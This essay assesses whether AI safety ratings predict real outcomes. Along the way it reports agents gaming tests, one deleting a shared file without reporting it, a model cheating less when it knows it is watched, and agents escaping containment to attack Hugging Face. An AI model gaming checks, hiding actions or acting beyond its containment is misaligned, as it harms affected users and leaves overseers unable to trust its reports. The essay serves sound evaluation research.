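The 2024 transparency index is a useful test because it kept all 100 indicators from 2023. The eight companies in both editions gained an average of 19 points, and AI21 Labs gained 50. Much of the rise came from what companies told the researchers during the process. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculate that this new information, which covered 16.6 indicators per company, added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

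This was mostly the intended effect. The index measures disclosure, so a company that publishes something new to score better has become more transparent. The company Writer, for instance, disclosed that building its model had caused 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. The 2025 edition had a similar effect on security disclosures. Eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, some for the first time.

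The rise in scores may still overstate how much the companies changed. Each company chose which of its models the researchers would assess, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have picked the one it was most open about. Some of the new openness also didn't last, as with AI21 Labs' energy figures.

IBM's score of 95 in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the samples' format. Copying the format does no harm if the answers are true and informative. IBM's answers included facts that most of its competitors did not disclose, such as an estimate that its model had cost $10 million to build.

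The same behaviour would be more worrying in a safety rating, because a developer can publish a policy without managing the risk. Doing Business had this weakness. Governments designed reforms to improve their ranks, and Rwanda had a ministry for the purpose, but Sandefur and Wadhwa note that a better score didn't reliably predict better answers in the bank's surveys of businesses. Some governments may have improved the rules on paper more than they improved how officials applied them.

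*Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) uses a 2020 change in Refinitiv's scoring method, which suddenly altered companies' scores, to examine whether the companies responded with more reporting or with action. When an AI rater changes its rubric and a developer's score drops, researchers could likewise check whether the developer then rewrites its documents or changes how it tests its models.

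A rater could also keep a few indicators hidden until it has finished collecting evidence. If a developer gains 20 percentage points on the published indicators and 18 on hidden ones about the same subjects, it has probably improved generally. If it gains only 2 on the hidden ones, it has probably focused on the published indicators. Anchor indicators are especially easy to prepare for because developers know they will be reused, so a rater that uses anchors has more reason to add hidden indicators.

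### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

The Future of Life Institute has changed its rubric much less. Its summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on serious incidents and military work. Both are in the Current Harms domain, so the indicators in the other five domains didn't change. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined.

xAI fell from fourth of eight companies to seventh of nine between these editions, and its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. The change in rank makes the fall look bigger than it was. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in the Future of Life Institute's December edition, so a drop of 0.2 would have put xAI last.

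| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, summer 2026 | Approximate effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | -0.05 |
| Current Harms | F | F | Little |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | -0.05 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | Little |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F | -0.17 |
| Information Sharing | C | D | -0.17 |

The two new indicators can't explain much of this. xAI already had an F in Current Harms. If an F means a score below 0.7, even a fall to zero in that domain would have lowered xAI's overall score by less than 0.12.

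A harsher panel might explain a little more. The scores of the other seven companies in both editions fell by an average of 0.11, and only Meta's rose. But six reviewers served on both panels, and several companies weakened their pause pledges in those months, so part of that general decline may be real.

Missing evidence is a more likely explanation for much of the rest. xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its two largest falls were in Governance and Information Sharing, where the survey matters most. If xAI had kept its December grades in both domains, it would have scored about 0.98 and come fifth. Refusing to answer made xAI less open, but it doesn't show that xAI treats whistleblowers worse than before.

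The most serious criticism of xAI's conduct hardly affected its score. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" people on a large scale. An F can't fall much further, so the drop of 0.52 may exaggerate the decline in xAI's governance and understate the harm its products did.

The institute still has the survey answers that xAI gave in 2025. It could ask the six returning reviewers to grade xAI's governance again with those answers added to the 2026 evidence. If the grade went back up to a D, the missing answers would explain the fall. If it stayed at an F, the reviewers must have seen something worse in the newer evidence or become stricter, and regrading the December evidence would show which.

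## Do low-rated developers have worse safety outcomes?

So far, the companies with the best safety grades have mostly done better in later tests of their models, and xAI has done badly. But the tests compare only a few companies, and Google's results depend heavily on which of its models the testers choose.

Comparing grades with later results tests a rubric's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast outcomes that matter. This is the strongest check on a rubric when people can count the outcomes, because it doesn't depend on graders' opinions or on what companies write about themselves. Investors, for example, can compare credit ratings with defaults. AI raters don't yet have a record of grades and outcomes to compare, but raters in other fields do.

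### Bad marks forecast better than good ones

KLD, the ESG rater that MSCI later bought, gave companies separate marks for environmental "concerns", such as heavy emissions, and "strengths", such as programmes to prevent pollution. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared both with companies' later pollution and violations of environmental rules. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute more and break more rules, though the difference was small but statistically significant. Strengths did not accurately predict either outcome.

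The concerns also summarised companies' past environmental performance fairly well, which may be why they predicted later performance. A company that polluted heavily last year will probably do so again next year, and a new programme may not change that. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD did not make the best use of public data, so a better rater could have predicted more from the same records.

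AI safety rubrics mostly score strengths, such as written commitments, pledges and bug bounties. If KLD's pattern holds for AI, the Future of Life Institute's indicator on serious incidents should predict later safety problems better than its Safety Frameworks domain does. A rater could test this by scoring what a company has done wrong separately from the safeguards it has announced, then comparing each score with later safety outcomes.

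### Ratings that were supposed to spot the next Enron

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, demand grew for commercial ratings of how well companies are governed. The largest rater, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), said its ratings could have helped some investors avoid "gigantic losses" in those scandals. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether four raters' scores forecast trouble. It used ratings of American companies from the end of 2005, when each rater covered between 1,565 and 6,714 companies, and compared them with later profits, market value and stock returns. It also compared them with 419 later restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and 191 class-action lawsuits.

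| Rater | Did higher-rated companies have fewer restatements? | Fewer lawsuits? | Better stock returns than their risk would predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | Yes | Only after adjusting for size and trading history | No |
| The Corporate Library | No | Only before adjusting | Yes |
| ISS | No | No | No |

Even the ratings that predicted outcomes did so weakly. Daines and colleagues tried to identify which of 1,489 companies rated by GMI restated, as 108 of them did. Using ordinary financial data alone, their statistical model flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. With GMI's rating added, it flagged 240, of which 28 restated. Adding the rating therefore identified 17 more restatements but produced 125 more false alarms. About 12% of the extra companies flagged did restate, compared with 7% of all the companies,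 so the rating added some information but not much. The result probably overstates how well the rating predicts restatements, because the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same data.

A prediction that no company would restate would have been correct 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the model with the rating. But that prediction would be useless because it would miss every restatement. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. Users have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more failure.

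ISS's rating, perhaps the best known of the four, had almost no predictive validity. ISS had weighted its 64 variables by how they correlated with companies' risk and past performance. Weights chosen that way can fit past data closely and still fail to predict future outcomes. An AI rater that adjusted its weights to match this year's incidents could have the same problem.

Audit Integrity did best. It looked mainly for suspicious patterns in companies' accounts rather than at how their boards were organised. Most of its success in predicting stock returns came from its lowest scores. Companies in its bottom tenth earned about 0.86 percentage points a month less than their risk would predict, while the rest did slightly better than predicted. Similarly, an F in the AI ratings might be informative even if the difference between a C+ and a C isn't.

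Daines and colleagues did not conclude that governance is unimportant. The raters may have measured it badly, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong outcomes or statistical model.

### The crash test that luxury cars failed

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which a quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as it might if the car clipped a tree. Most new cars did well in the institute's older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier. In the new test, only three of the first 11 mid-size luxury and near-luxury cars got one of the top two ratings, and models from Mercedes, Audi and Lexus got the lowest rating.

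The institute already had evidence that the test measured something important, so the failure of some of the most expensive cars on the road was not a good reason to dismiss it. In 2009 its researchers had looked at serious frontal crashes involving cars that did well in the older test, and nearly a quarter were the type of crash the new test covers.

The institute's researchers later compared the ratings with driver deaths. Drivers of cars with the top rating in the new test were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating. For the older test, the difference was 46%. The new test's low grades therefore reflected a real weakness, but a smaller one than a reader might have guessed from the word "poor".

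Carmakers responded by strengthening their cars, but some improved mainly the side that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with the top rating on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating there too.

AI raters can't yet copy this method because they don't have comparable data on outcomes. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and the police record those deaths whether or not carmakers want them to. The nearest substitutes in AI are outside tests, which researchers can run in the same way on every developer's models.

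### Did the better-rated companies have stronger safeguards?

FAR.AI and the testing company Gray Swan published results for the same four companies in the second half of 2026, after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its summer scores.

| Developer | Institute's score | Estimated cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards (FAR.AI, July) | Share of runs in which a model cheated (Gray Swan, December) |
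|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5: $58 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

FAR.AI's results are in the order that the institute's scores would predict, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied. If the outcomes were unrelated to the scores, this would happen one time in 12, because each of the six possible pairs of companies would be equally likely to come out on top, and the other two could finish in either order.

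According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A lack of known defences therefore can't explain xAI's and Google's poor results.

Strong safeguards can still fail. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 because someone had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, dealt with the problem and restored access on 1 July. FAR.AI published its results at the end of July. A test in mid-June might have placed Anthropic lower.

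The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own security leaderboard that August. Further down, F5's ranking matches the institute's grades less closely. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave a model from Alibaba's Qwen family 93.2 out of 100, slightly above two small OpenAI models, although the institute gave OpenAI more than twice Alibaba Cloud's safety score. This is weak evidence against the institute's order, because the Qwen model led by only one or two points and neither OpenAI model was the company's best.

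### Do their agents cheat less?

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

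The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7.

The institute's order of the four companies differs from Gray Swan's only in that Anthropic and OpenAI change places. The sum of the squared differences in rank is therefore 2, and the rank correlation is

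1 - (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

A correlation of 0.8 among four companies is weak evidence. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the institute's order, so a random order would do as well one time in six. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

The result also depends on which Google model represents the company. Gray Swan found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, a higher rate than Grok 4.7's. Using that model instead of Gemini 4 Neon puts Google last and lowers the correlation to 0.6. A third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The gap between the best and worst of these three Google models is larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7, so no single grade for the company could predict all its models' results. Anyone running this check should decide before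 seeing the results whether to use each company's newest model, its most widely used one or its worst.

xAI is the easy case, because it does badly in the institute's index, FAR.AI's tests and Gray Swan's. Google is harder. The institute places it close to OpenAI, with a C. FAR.AI's results place it much closer to xAI, and Gray Swan's could support either view. Google DeepMind may well do a lot of testing and safety research and still release some models with weak safeguards. In that case its C could be a fair summary of its safety work, but a poor guide for someone who wants to know how easily people could misuse its models.

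#### Does the index add anything to a simple benchmark?

Some of this agreement could be circular, because the institute's grades already reflect model tests. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists average safety benchmark scores from November 2025: 0.98 for OpenAI's model, 0.97 for Anthropic's, 0.91 for Google's and 0.84 for xAI's. A reviewer who saw how well a company's last model refused harmful requests would have a good idea of how the next one would do. Removing the Current Harms domain, which contains these results, from the institute's scores doesn't change the order of the four companies, so the agreement doesn't depend on the benchmarks alone.

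But the benchmark scores rank the four companies in the same order as Gray Swan's main results did a year later. A single average from November 2025 therefore predicted that order slightly better than an index with 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts. Four companies are far too few to show that the benchmark predicts better in general. Still, the comparison is useful because an elaborate rating should predict something that a simpler measure can't, which is why Daines and colleagues compared GMI's rating with ordinary financial data.

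#### Can a model tell when it is being tested?

A low cheating rate in a test may not mean a low rate in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

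Nobody knows whether Fable 5.2 treats Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. If it does, and it cheats about five times as often in ordinary use, as in peralice's experiment, its cheating rate in ordinary use would be about 20%. Anthropic would then fall behind Google's best model, and the correlation with the institute's scores would drop from 0.8 to 0.4.

Estimates also vary greatly between studies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it checked from a similar benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds, because the AI system it uses to spot cheating may miss some cases. Readers can compare companies' rates within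 one study, but not across studies.

### Why the best-rated companies report the most break-ins

Counts of real-world incidents are misleading so far, although incidents look like a better check than tests. In 2026, several companies' models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests that should have kept them contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases, in which the models had been told they were in a simulation but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes in August. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

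Those four companies are also the four with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. Someone who simply counted disclosures would conclude that high grades go with dangerous behaviour. A better explanation is that the number of incidents a company reports depends on much more than how careful it is:

Reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that the company notices × share that it discloses

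An invented example shows how far this can distort a comparison.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests it runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Escapes per 1,000 tests | 1 | 10 |
| Escapes that happen | 10 | 10 |
| Share it notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Escapes it reports | 8 | 1 |

The careful developer reports eight times as many escapes, although its tests are only a tenth as likely to produce one. A candid company looks even worse if its models are more capable, because a weak model couldn't break into anyone's systems even without safeguards. Daines and colleagues noted the same problem with restatements, since a company has to be run well enough to discover that its accounts are wrong before it can correct them.

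People also disagree on what counts as one incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents contacted one another on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Most people would call this one incident, but a list could also count it as 700. METR could give these figures only because OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises for six days. A company that refused such access would have left a shorter and less alarming record.

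Reviewers should still mark a company down when a test connects a model to the internet by mistake, because that is a failure of containment. But a rubric that subtracted points for every disclosed incident would reward companies for not looking for incidents. The account of each incident is often more useful than the total number because it shows what went wrong.

Reports from outsiders solve only part of the problem. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The companies couldn't hide what the evaluators saw, but evaluators can find faults only in the models they test. User complaints are similarly biased toward popular products. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607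 public reports of misbehaving agents, mainly from sites that programmers use. It describes them as reports, not verified events, and an AI classifier rated only 3.4% of them severe.

Dividing incidents by the amount of use would make the counts fairer, but companies rarely publish usage figures. Researchers can reasonably adjust for the number of users, but adjusting for the strength of a model's safeguards could hide the effect they are looking for, because good management prevents incidents partly through strong safeguards.

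### What could stand in for a catastrophe?

The raters care most about catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, but catastrophes are too rare to serve as the check. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful one has about a 99% chance. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a developer was careless should still think there is a 48% chance after ten years without a catastrophe.

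Adding more companies doesn't help much. With five careless developers and four careful ones, there is a 42% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. There is a 58% chance of none, which would leave the raters with nothing to compare with their grades. If a catastrophe did happen, it would be a single case, and it could happen to a careful company through bad luck.

Researchers therefore need outcomes that happen more often and have some connection with the severe ones. How hard it is to break a model's safeguards is a good candidate, because it bears directly on misuse and outsiders can measure it the same way for every company. Cheating is a less direct measure, but Cawley (2026) argues for it in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA reports some support from an Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training went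 on to misbehave in more serious ways. Researchers could also record how long a company takes to fix a dangerous flaw after an outsider reports it, which would reveal more about the company's management than a test of the model does.

A company that trained its models to pass FAR.AI's or Gray Swan's tests could improve its results without making the models much safer, like the carmakers that strengthened one side of their cars. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes its tests harder to train for.

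The Future of Life Institute could use its next edition to properly test whether its scores predict safety outcomes. Before anyone had tested the companies' next models, it would name the outcomes it expected its scores to predict and the model that would represent each company. A testing group that had no part in the grading would then measure those outcomes for all nine companies. With nine companies, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more between scores and outcomes would happen by chance only about one time in 20. The institute could also check whether its full index predicted the results better than last year's benchmark scores did, and which of its six domains predicted them.

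## Do the raters' interests and values shape the grades?

Companies don't pay the Future of Life Institute for their grades, but the institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and low grades help it make that case. This interest could make all the grades too low, though it is less likely to change how the companies rank. In the best-documented case of raters' interests distorting their ratings, the ratings were too high. Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

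### How risky mortgages got top ratings

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling thousands of home loans and dividing the borrowers' payments among investors in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so they lost nothing until losses had wiped out the tranches below. Banks also made collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) by pooling tranches from many deals and dividing the income again. Few investors could judge these products themselves, so they relied on credit ratings, with AAA for the safest investments.

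The banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared this to one of the parties in a court case paying the judge's salary. The three largest rating agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly because of complex products like these. Investors in AAA securities had historically expected to lose less than 0.05%. By April 2010, the agencies had downgraded to "junk" 93% of the 2006 AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) and 91% of the 2007 ones.

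These failures don't prove bias, because an honest agency with a bad model could have made the same mistakes. Standard & Poor's (S&P) said that, like many others, it had not foreseen how fast and far the housing market would fall, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Levin acknowledged that the agencies had little data on how the newer kinds of mortgage would perform.

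*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) separates bias from a bad model by comparing the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own main model, which gave the share of each deal that could be AAA. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's results were upward. On average, the agency rated about 12 percentage points more of a deal AAA than its model supported. In the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, it raised the AAA share from the model's 43% to 69%.

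Insurance and the experience of a deal's managers didn't explain the adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. A bad model could explain why the agency misjudged the housing market, but not why it so often adjusted the model's results in the banks' favour.

Competition seems to have made this worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them, so two raters under the same pressure can agree and both be wrong.

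The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013. According to the department, S&P and its parent company agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and lawsuits by 19 states and the District of Columbia. The parent company pointed out that the deal contained "no findings of violations of law", according to WUNC's *S&P Pays Nearly $1.38B To Settle Mortgage Crisis Claims* (2015).

S&P did agree to a statement of facts, the Justice Department's *Annex 1*. S&P's code of practice had promised since 2004 that fees would play no part in its ratings. But in July 2005 S&P slowed the release of an updated CDO model after an investment bank said S&P would lose business because of it. In February 2007 the staff who monitored existing ratings wanted to issue public warnings about tranches from around 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included people who rated new deals approved warnings for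 only 11. Until July, S&P kept rating new CDOs without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected.

Credit rating agencies were biased in favor of the companies they rated, because those companies were their customers. The bias became apparent when borrowers defaulted in large numbers, because anyone could then compare the ratings with what happened. Raters of AI developers have no comparable record of outcomes, so a bias for or against the developers could last much longer.

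The case also shows that a written promise of independence is a weak safeguard. Griffin and Tang could detect the adjustments only because they had data from inside the rating process. Outsiders have something similar to check in SaferAI's published reasons, but not in the Future of Life Institute's grades, which are confidential.

### Which way would an AI rater lean?

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in giving low grades. Its chair, Max Tegmark, wants "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Good grades would weaken the argument for such a regulator.

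The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", left all the grading to them, and searched for evidence in the same way for every company. But it also chose the indicators and wrote the grading sheets, so between those choices and its choice of reviewers, it could influence the results without grading anyone.

Axios described three of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, as having significant concerns about advanced AI. A fourth, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

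Being worried about AI isn't itself a bias. An engineer who has studied a bridge and thinks it might collapse may be right. But a worried reviewer may still grade more strictly than other equally qualified experts.

If the three reviewers Axios named graded every company in every domain, and each was a full letter grade too harsh, the published scores would be roughly 0.43 points (3/7) too low. Correcting them would give Anthropic a B, OpenAI a B-, Google DeepMind a C+, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. Harshness on that scale would make the leaders look worse than they are, but it wouldn't account for the low grades at the bottom.

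The other raters have ties that could lead them to grade a company too generously. SaferAI ranked G42 third of twelve after helping it write its framework, and the researchers who checked the marks also work for SaferAI. Someone outside the organisation could check for bias by rescoring the framework with the company's name removed.

One transparency index author joined Google after the scores were final. Hoping to work there could have influenced the author earlier, but there is little sign of this in the results. Google scored below the index's average in 2024 and about average in 2025. The index's yes-or-no indicators also leave less room for favouritism than letter grades do.

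Bias in the companies' favor is more likely to enter through the evidence that raters use. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outside groups that test their models, and the Future of Life Institute says this limits the testers' independence. The companies that signed the White House accord are also to hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has the same reason to be lenient that S&P had, and a rater who trusts the auditor's report could unknowingly grade the company too generously.

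### Marks for supporting the rater's own campaign

The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. One of the ten indicators in its Information Sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed a statement from October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute recruited public figures to sign it, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

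Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That would be a fair reason to count endorsements if the companies that signed were also careful in practice, but Z.ai's case suggests that they may not be. Z.ai got an F for Existential Safety, and the institute's report describes its reliance on government guidance in this area as "complete passivity".

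The indicator has a small effect on scores but could change some letter grades. Suppose reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, gave Z.ai an A+ for its chief executive's signature, and gave the others nothing.

| Developer | Published score and grade | Without the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66, C+ | 2.72, B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | 2.33, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01, C | 2.06, C |
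| Z.ai | 0.88, D- | 0.82, D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87, D- | 0.89, D- |

The other four companies' letter grades wouldn't change. So the headline that no company did better than a C+ may depend on an indicator that most AI companies would find hard to meet without opposing their own business plans. The indicator could be fair in a rating of companies' policy positions, but the institute would do better to report it separately in a rating of safety practice.

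### Why an interest doesn't refute a grade

S&P's interest in its clients' business was a reason to check its ratings, but it was the defaults that proved them wrong. The agencies had the same conflict of interest when companies paid them to rate ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. According to Griffin and Tang's draft, about 88% of AAA corporate ratings had survived from one year to the next since 1920, while only 37% of the original AAA ratings in their CDO sample were intact by July 2009. These figures cover different lengths of time, but the contrast is large.

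A known bias changes how much a reader can learn from a grade. In the invented example in the next table, a neutral rater gives low grades to 90% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. For a harsh rater, the figures are 95% and 50%, and for a lenient rater, they are 50% and 5%. Before seeing a grade, the reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careless or careful.

| Rater | Chance that a developer with a low grade is careless | Chance that a developer with a good grade is careful |
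|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 90% |
| Harsh | 66% | 91% |
| Lenient | 91% | 66% |

A low grade from a harsh rater is still evidence that the developer is careless, though weaker evidence than the same grade from a neutral rater. A good grade from a harsh rater is strong evidence that the developer is careful, because the rater did not want to give it. The Future of Life Institute's B+ for Anthropic on information sharing is therefore harder to attribute to campaigning than its F for Meta on existential safety.

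Graded companies have interests too, and their objections deserve the same treatment. In July 2025 the Guardian reported Google DeepMind's complaint that the institute's index and a similar assessment didn't take into account all of the company's safety work. The company would benefit if people believed this, but it may still be true. Google DeepMind could support its objection by publishing the missing work or letting an auditor see it.

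The replies to the next edition were vaguer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety and governance as its models advanced, which isn't an objection to any particular grade. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated response, "Legacy media lies," which gives readers nothing to check. Mistral's complaint in 2026 that the index penalises open models was more useful, because outsiders can estimate how many marks the company lost on the relevant indicators.

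### The dispute over pause pledges

Some disagreements about the grades come more from values than from bias. A grader is biased if an interest or prejudice leads them to misapply the standard they claim to use. But two honest graders can also disagree because one thinks a responsible company must do something the other thinks is unnecessary or even harmful. The companies' pledges to pause are the clearest example.

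In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The new Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)|
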